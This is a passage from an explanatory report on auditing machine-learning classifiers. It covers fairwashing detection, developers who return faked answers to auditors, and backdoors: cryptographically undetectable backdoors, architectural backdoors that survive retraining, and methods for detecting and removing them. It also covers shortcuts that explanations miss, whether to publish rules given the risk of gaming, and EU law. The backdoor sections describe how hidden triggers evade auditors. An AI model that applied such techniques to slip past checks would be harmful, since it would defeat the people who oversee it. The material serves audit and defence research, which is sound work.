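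Comparing the kinds of mistake the rules make in each group reveals more than comparing fidelity. In the bank example, fidelity is 95% for both men and women, but the rules refuse 50 of the 300 men whom the network approved and none of the 200 women it approved. They also approve 50 of the 800 women whom the network refused and none of the 700 men it refused. *Washing The Unwashable* (Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues, 2022) presents a detector called FRAUD-Detect, which compares these rates between groups and raises an alarm if they differ by more than a threshold. It needs the decisions people received and the ability to query the published explanation, but no access to the model.

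The threshold can't be zero, because honest rules also tend to understate a gap. Let T be the share of the model's approvals that the rules also approve, and F the share of its refusals that the rules approve. If both shares are the same in the two groups, then

gap of rules = (T − F) × gap of model

With T at 0.9 and F at 0.1, rules extracted honestly would show a gap of 8 points when the model's gap is 10. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) likewise warns that some difference in fidelity between groups is inevitable whenever the rules are imperfect.

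In the experiments, the detector's measure of difference rose as the fairwashing became more severe. For decision trees that explained a random forest's predictions of reoffending, halving the gap made the measure about four times as large. Shamsabadi and colleagues also tried to evade their own detector with explanations built to stay under its threshold. For one model with a gap of 0.214, a threshold of 0.2 let through an explanation with no gap. At a threshold of 0.1, the smallest gap that escaped detection was 0.107. So even the stricter threshold let a developer hide half the unfairness, and lowering the threshold further risks accusing honest developers.

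If an auditor can query the model, it is simpler to ignore the rules and measure the gap directly. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks to audit 1,650 classifiers. More queries or a larger auditing network reduced the error in the estimated gap by up to 0.10, while access to the classifier's internal layers reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03, as expected, since the gap depends only on the outputs. An auditor can also detect the use of race by changing only that entry and checking whether the output changes.

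All of this assumes that the developer returns the model's real answers. Goyal and colleagues also tested a developer who sometimes returned the model's answer to a different input. They scored detection by the chance that a faked answer looks more suspicious than an honest one, so guessing scores 0.5. Auditors who saw only the model's decisions scored about 0.5 however many queries they made. Seeing the raw score behind each decision added 0.08 on average, the last hidden layer another 0.06 and the first hidden layer another 0.05. Access to internals therefore matters more for catching a dishonest developer than for measuring unfairness, though an average score of about 0.7 still leaves many fakes undetected. The test used small classifiers with only five inputs and did not cover faked rules.

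### Backdoors

A backdoor is hidden behaviour planted in a model that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Suppose somebody has trained the sheepfold camera to output "no wolf" whenever a certain yellow sticker is in view. None of the auditor's photographs contains the sticker, so the rule "snow and tree, if and only if wolf" has the same fidelity as it would without the backdoor. Random testing would almost certainly miss the trigger too.

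The extracted rules could reveal a backdoor if "yellow sticker" is on the concept list and f depends on it heavily, because the entropy-based method will then keep it as a relevant concept. Every row of the truth table has a 0 in that column, so the rule becomes "snow and tree and no yellow sticker, therefore wolf", which should prompt an auditor to investigate the sticker. An attacker can avoid this by using a trigger that isn't on the list, or by planting the backdoor in the concept encoder, g.

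In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved that someone can plant a backdoor in a network's weights so that no efficient program can distinguish them from clean weights (cited in Childress, Collyer and Knapp, *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning*, 2025). The 2022 paper has two main results, which differ in what the auditor can see.

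One result is that an attacker can hide a fault in any classifier from auditors who can only send it queries. The attacker adds a component that changes the classifier's answer when the input contains a valid digital signature, a code that proves who sent a message. Only someone with the attacker's secret key can produce a valid signature. To find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original, an auditor would have to forge a signature, which cryptographers assume is infeasible. An auditor who could read the model's code might still notice the component.

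The other result covers auditors who can see all the weights and the training data, but it applies to a much narrower class of models. These models have one hidden layer with randomly drawn weights, and training adjusts only what comes after it. A dishonest trainer draws the random weights from a slightly different distribution, which contains a secret direction. Shifting an input a little in that direction changes the answer. An auditor could tell the two distributions apart only by solving a problem that cryptographers believe is intractable. The proof doesn't extend to the deep networks that classify photographs.

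Both results apply to rule extraction too. An extraction program that reliably produced a rule that included the trigger would be an efficient test for the backdoor, and the proofs show that no such test exists under these conditions.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

In 2025, Goldwasser, Vaikuntanathan, Jonathan Shafer and Neekon Vafa showed that a user can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. Their method works out the answer to a suspicious input from the model's answers to other, randomly chosen inputs, and never relies on its answer to the suspicious one. If the correct answers follow a linear function, for instance, then f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r) for any r. Say the correct answer is 3x and the attacker has corrupted the answer at x = 10. The user picks a random r, such as 4, asks the model about 14 and 4, and subtracts the answers to get 42 − 12 = 30. The attacker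 can't predict which inputs the user will send, so a trigger in the original input has no effect.

The guarantee holds only if the correct answers are close to a suitable function, such as a linear function or a polynomial. Nobody knows of such a function for recognising wolves, so the method doesn't yet protect a camera.

Another way to remove a backdoor without finding it first is to reset all the weights and retrain the network on clean data. This works if the backdoor is in the weights, but some attackers build it into the network's structure, as an extra branch that does nothing until the trigger appears. Childress and colleagues report an experiment in which a structural backdoor still worked 96.2% of the time after a full reset and retraining, while an ordinary backdoor's success rate fell below 2%. In a related user study, only 37% of professional reviewers noticed the extra branch.

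### Finding ordinary backdoors

Most attackers don't use cryptography, and auditors have a better chance against them. In *DeBackdoor*, Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues (2025) search for the trigger using only queries and a few clean images. Their program pastes a random patch into the images and measures how strongly the model moves towards a particular wrong label. It then changes the patch's colours, shape or position, keeps changes that strengthen the effect, and occasionally accepts a worse patch to avoid getting stuck. They report almost perfect detection across a range of attacks. However, the auditor has to know the general type of trigger, such as a patch or a colour filter. The search also needs partly correct triggers to have some effect, so it can't work towards a trigger that relies on a digital signature, because a partly correct signature has no effect.

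Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths*, look inside the network instead. They planted a backdoor in an intrusion detector with 121 input features by altering 1% of its data. The trigger, a maximum "time to live" (TTL) value of 66, made the detector classify attacks as harmless. Normal values ran from 62 to 64.

For a single input, a network of ReLU neurons reduces to a weighted sum of the features. The contribution of feature j to the decision on input i is therefore

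φ_ij = β_ij × x_ij

where x_ij is the feature's value and β_ij its weight in that sum. The method has three steps:

1. Calculate the contributions for every flow that the detector classified as harmless.
2. Group flows with similar contributions.
3. Compare each smaller group with the largest, and list the features whose average contributions differ most.

This produced one large group and one small one, and maximum TTL separated them best. All 3,233 flows in the small group had the value 66, compared with three of about 38,600 in the large group. To remove the backdoor, the team found the connections that triggered flows typically used and deleted those leading from the TTL feature into the first hidden layer. They did not retrain the network. In a second experiment, the trigger used both the maximum and minimum TTL. The table gives the percentage of attacks that the detector recognised:

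| Trigger | Without trigger: before | Without trigger: after | With trigger: before | With trigger: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum TTL | 91.34 | 90.91 | 5.19 | 90.91 |
| Maximum and minimum TTL | 90.91 | 90.91 | 0.00 | 90.48 |

The method outputs groups and a ranking of features, so an analyst has to work out the rule "maximum TTL of 66, therefore harmless" from the values in the small group. That was easy here but would be harder if the trigger involved many features. Høyheim and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't distinguish a planted trigger from a strong accidental correlation, so an expert has to judge the result.

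The main limitation is that the auditor's data must already contain the trigger. This is realistic for a company that trained its own detector on a poisoned public dataset, but not for one that downloaded a finished model. The team also tested the method only on backdoors it had planted itself, in one dataset.

### Shortcuts nobody suspects

An honest developer may also publish an explanation that misses a fault. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations reveal a shortcut that the user has no reason to suspect. They took hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, added a signal (a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background) to the images of one class, and trained networks on the results. They counted a network as faulty if adding the signal to other images moved more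 than 85% of them into that class.

They tested three types of explanation, none of which produces logic rules or decision trees:

- Heat maps show which pixels mattered.
- TCAV measures how much a decision depends on a concept that the user names.
- Influence functions rank the training images by their effect on a decision.

When an image contained the tag, the heat maps for a faulty network highlighted it. But they often highlighted it for sound networks too, and maps of images without the tag did not clearly show the fault. The blurred background was hard to detect even when the team knew to look for it.

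Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog classifier. The scale ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). These are the median ratings for the faulty classifier:

| Explanation | Not told about possible shortcuts | Told about them |
|---|---|---|
| Heat map | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 |
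| None | 4 | 4 |

Explanations made people more cautious, but only those who had TCAV and knew what to look for leaned towards rejecting the classifier. Influence functions also made people who had no warning more cautious about a sound classifier, lowering its median rating from 4 to 3.

Rules built from concepts probably share TCAV's weakness. If "hospital tag" isn't on the concept list, no extracted rule can include it, even if the network depends on it. Rules about raw inputs don't have this limitation. For example, Trustee's tree pointed to byte 49 in the VPN data, although nobody had flagged that byte beforehand.

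## Who should be shown the rules?

A developer can publish all the extracted rules, tell each person the rule that applied to their case, show the rules only to auditors and courts, or keep them secret.

| Who sees the rules | Affected person | Auditor | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Can plan before applying and check a decision afterwards | Can look for suspicious conditions, but needs the model to check fidelity | Gets the whole list without sending a query |
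| Each person, for their own case | Learns what counted against them | Sees only the cases that people pass on | Has to collect the rules case by case |
| Auditors and courts | Depends on somebody else's check | Gets the rules and, with enough authority, the model | Gets nothing unless the rules leak |
| Nobody outside | Has to guess | Has to query the model | Has to query the model and guess |

If the rule set is short, explaining each decision separately slows an attacker only a little, because refused applicants can compare their letters and piece together the whole set. Showing the rules only to auditors prevents this, but then everyone else has to trust that the auditors did more than read a favorable summary.

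Even a malware detector affects people who would like an explanation, such as the makers of harmless programs that it wrongly flags. The operator can't easily give them one without also giving it to malware authors, who can submit files and complain too.

### The argument over secrecy

In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. Only the key, which is easy to replace, has to be secret. Security engineers now apply Kerckhoffs's principle to all kinds of systems. It implies that a classifier's developer should assume attackers already know the rules.

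*Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) quotes a warning by Moritz Hardt and colleagues that information about a classifier may leak, and that outsiders can often learn it from the classifier's decisions. The paper gives the example of SCHUFA, the secret German credit score, which a campaign tried to reverse engineer using data donated by the public. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) recounts a press report about a fraudster who studied a phone-based lender for several months using 30 SIM cards, worked out how it approved loans, and took $30,000 in one day. The lender's secrecy had delayed the attack, but it also meant the lender had no warning.

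The case for secrecy is that a leaked cryptographic key can be replaced in minutes, but a classifier's shortcut comes from its training data and may survive retraining. When Beltiukov and colleagues removed shortcuts from their password-guessing detectors, they had to collect new data twice. One edit by Mu and Andreas fooled several networks trained on the same scenes, so replacing one of those networks with another would not have helped. Publishing such a rule before the developer has better data gives attackers a working method that the developer can't quickly stop.

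Many companies keep their rules secret and retrain them regularly, which can fail badly. In one simulation by Björkegren and colleagues, a standard rule had a squared error of 0.25 on its training data and about 4,200 once people changed their behaviour in response to it. Retraining on the new behaviour cut the error to about 1,500, but the next retraining put it back above 4,200. After a thousand rounds, it was still swinging between about 1,100 and 8,400. A rule designed to anticipate people's responses had an error of 6.9. The team chose the settings to show how much damage gaming can do, so these numbers are not typical.

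The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because Kerckhoffs's principle is a standard for design and doesn't require anyone to publish. A developer can design a system assuming that attackers know the rules, and still withhold a rule that exposes a shortcut until the shortcut is gone. Security researchers often handle software flaws this way, reporting them privately and publishing after the repair. The harder case is a developer who keeps the rules secret and never repairs the fault, because the secrecy then also protects the developer from complaints.

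### A field experiment in Kenya

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight measured how much harm disclosure does when real people can gain from it. They first reported the experiment in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), but the results here are from the 2025 version unless stated otherwise. They recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi and installed an app that recorded how they used their phones, including how many calls and texts they made. The app imitated the ones many Kenyans use to borrow small sums, which use this kind of data to calculate credit scores.

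The experiment had two stages:

1. In some weeks participants received a flat payment, which showed their normal behaviour. In others they were paid for changing one randomly chosen behaviour, for example 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. The team used the responses to estimate how costly each behaviour is to change.
2. Participants could then earn up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, if the app guessed that they were, say, a high earner. The team randomly varied whether the app used a standard rule or one designed to anticipate gaming, and whether participants saw the rule. Those who saw it also had a calculator that showed what each change would earn.

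To imitate the tricks people would discover over time, the team held focus groups on how to change each behaviour and discussed the methods with every participant.

The rules were weighted sums of at most three behaviours. In the team's model, a person changes a behaviour until the next step costs more than it earns. If the rule pays β for each unit and the cost of changing by z units is ½cz², then

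change = β ÷ c  and  extra payment = β² ÷ c

The standard rule for income subtracted 0.395 cents for each text sent, and the estimated c for texts was 0.035, so the model predicts about 11 fewer texts a week and 4.5 cents of extra payment. The robust rule subtracted only 0.107 cents per text, which lowers the prediction to 3 fewer texts and 0.3 cents of extra payment. The gain depends on the square of the weight, so cutting the weight to about a quarter removes over 90% of the gain.

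If everyone gamed the rule equally, the designer could correct for this by subtracting the same amount from every score. Gaming does damage because some people are better at it than others. A person at the 90th percentile of this ability found gaming the rule about twice as easy as a person at the 10th.

The table gives the typical error (root mean square) between what people were paid and what they should have been paid given their real characteristics, pooled over all the targets:

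| Rule | Hidden | Shown |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Designed to anticipate gaming | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Showing the standard rule raised the error by 23%. An owner who replaced a hidden standard rule with a published robust one would see the error rise by only 9.3%. The standard errors of these figures are 5.9 and 4.2 percentage points, and for the income rule alone the differences were too small to distinguish from chance.

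Participants who could not see the rule were bad at guessing it. Only 38.5% of the estimated changes in their behaviour were in the direction the rule rewarded, compared with 75.4% for those who saw it. Most of the individual changes were not statistically significant, but the overall pattern suggests that a readable rule helps people with no technical training.

The result applies only partly to extracted rules. The participants saw the exact rule that determined their payment, while a rule extracted from a neural network usually only approximates the network. The phone data predicted income very poorly (R² of about 0.03), so the rules made large errors even without gaming. A professional fraudster would also try harder than someone who could earn at most $10 a week.

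A developer can estimate the loss from disclosure before deciding whether to disclose, because the first stage doesn't reveal the final rule. In the 2020 version, the team used a model to predict a loss of at most 4%, but measured up to 8% in the experiment. Such an estimate is useful, but a cautious developer would allow for twice the predicted loss.

### When hiding a rule hurts its owner

Ghalme and colleagues show that secrecy can make a classifier less accurate. In their model, people know exactly what any change to their features would cost, and they make one only if it gets them approved and costs less than the approval is worth to them. If the rule is hidden, they estimate it from other people's results and aim for the estimate. The price of opacity is the owner's error rate when people respond to their estimate, minus the error rate when they respond to the real rule:

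price of opacity = err(f, f̂) − err(f, f)

Here f is the owner's classifier and f̂ is what people believe it is. When the price is positive, the owner would do better to publish f.

Suppose a bank scores loan applicants, and only those with a natural score of 50 or more would repay. Anyone can raise their score by up to 10 points through tricks that don't affect repayment. The bank knows this and sets the pass mark at 60. If it publishes the mark, everyone from 50 to 59 moves up to 60 and passes, everyone below 50 falls short, and the bank makes no mistakes.

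Now suppose the bank hides the mark and applicants believe it is 59. Those with scores from 50 to 58 raise them to 59, those already at 59 do nothing, and the bank refuses them all. If 1% of applicants have each score, the belief and the real rule disagree about only 1% of people, but the bank wrongly refuses 10%. Ghalme and colleagues call the people whose result changes in this way the enlargement set. It can be much larger than the original disagreement because people who change their features gather at the boundary.

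The price can also be negative. If the bank had ignored gaming and set the mark at 50, publishing it would let in everyone from 40 to 49, none of whom would repay. If it hid the mark and applicants guessed 49, they would stop one point short and the bank would make no mistakes. In these examples, secrecy helps a bank whose rule ignores gaming and harms one whose rule accounts for it. The paper proves a sufficient condition for the price to be positive, based on how many people are in the enlargement set. In its experiments on a large set of loan requests, the price could be substantial, and secrecy disproportionately harmed people with few social connections, who have fewer results to learn from.

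The harm arises because the owner doesn't know what applicants believe. If the owner can predict what they believe, it can design the classifier for that belief.

If a bank publishes rules that only approximate its network, applicants will use them to predict the network's decisions and change their applications until they just satisfy the rules. This puts them at the rules' decision boundary, where the rules and the network are most likely to disagree. Fidelity measured on applicants who hadn't seen the rules will therefore overstate how often the rules match the network for those who have. The bank could avoid this by deciding applications with the published rules, or by promising to honour them when the network disagrees.

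### Gaming and real improvement

Both studies concern changes that affect only the measurement. Ghalme and colleagues give the example of holding several credit cards, which can raise a credit score without making anyone more likely to repay. The owner should want some other responses. Björkegren and colleagues point out that a student who studies because of an exam learns the subject. Similarly, a borrower who pays off a debt because a rule includes it presumably becomes safer to lend to.

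A change counts as gaming if it leaves the true label the same, but an extracted rule describes only what the network responds to. A malware author who adds debugging information to escape a detector's rule leaves the program just as harmful, while one who removes the section that the program can both write to and run may lose a way of injecting code. Someone who knows how malware works has to tell these cases apart.

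Before publishing the rules, a developer could ask how easily people can change each condition, and whether changing it makes the decision they want more justified. If a condition is easy to change and changing it doesn't make the decision more justified, that is a reason to fix the model first. The Kenyan team tested whether experts can judge how easy a condition is to change without an experiment. They asked 177 people, including researchers and online workers, to predict how participants would respond to payments. The costs implied by the predictions were too low, but their correlation with the measured costs was 0.75, so a developer could probably rely on experts to rank the conditions by how hard they are to change.

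Publishing a rule about something that really matters can lead people to improve, but publishing a shortcut mainly rewards people who game it, because satisfying it improves nothing. So the rules an auditor would be most pleased to find are often the most harmful to publish before the network is repaired.

### What EU law requires

European Union law gives affected people a right to an explanation, but none of the provisions discussed here requires logic rules. The main ruling is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her only that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting", and the score it sent her suggested that her credit was very good. It argued that trade secrecy protected the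 rest.

The Court held that Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, lets the person affected demand an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The Court added that the Austrian court could accept an explanation of how far different personal data would have led to a different result.

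A short extracted rule could meet the demand for clarity, but an approximate one may not count as what was "actually applied". A company can easily check that the rule gives the network's answer for a particular person. But the VPN tree that Jacobs and colleagues extracted matched its network on every test case and was still wrong about what would happen after a change. To tell someone what would have altered the result, the company should run the changed data through the network itself.

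The Court ruled that a company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. A national law can't replace this case-by-case decision with a general rule excluding trade secrets. The ruling combines two of the options in the table, full disclosure to an authority and a limited explanation for the person.

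The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, adds three relevant provisions for "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as credit scoring and hiring, and Annex I covers AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed part of the Act. As of December 2026 the position is:

| Provision | Requirement | Applies from |
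|---|---|---|
| Article 13, transparency | Organisations that use the system must be able to interpret its output, and must receive instructions | 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
| Article 15, cybersecurity | The system must be suitably accurate, robust and secure | The same dates |
| Article 86, explanation | An affected person can ask the organisation that made the decision to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026 |

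High-risk systems on the market before the postponed dates are largely exempt unless their design later changes significantly. However, those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

Article 13 concerns the organisation that uses the system, such as a bank that buys a scoring model, and doesn't require publication. A developer could include extracted rules in the instructions or meet the article's requirement in other ways. Article 15 requires measures, where appropriate, against adversarial examples, poisoned training data and attacks on confidentiality, but it doesn't require developers to keep their rules secret. A developer who publishes them would still have to show that the system withstands attacks by people who have read them, which is close to what Kerckhoffs recommended.

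Article 86 covers some decisions that the GDPR provision misses, because it also applies when a person made the decision with the system's help. It is limited to the uses listed in Annex III, excluding critical infrastructure, and does not apply where other EU law already grants the same right. The 2026 amendment did not postpone Article 86, but it did postpone the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so it is doubtful whether anyone can rely on the article before December 2027.

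Authorities can demand much more than the public. Under the GDPR, a data protection authority can obtain all the information it needs for its work, and its staff have a duty of secrecy. The EU's AI Office supervises only some AI systems, including many that companies build on their own general-purpose models. Under the 2026 amendment, it can order these companies to give access to their systems and explain them, and it can appoint outside auditors. An auditor with that access can test the model directly instead of relying on rules that the developer has chosen.
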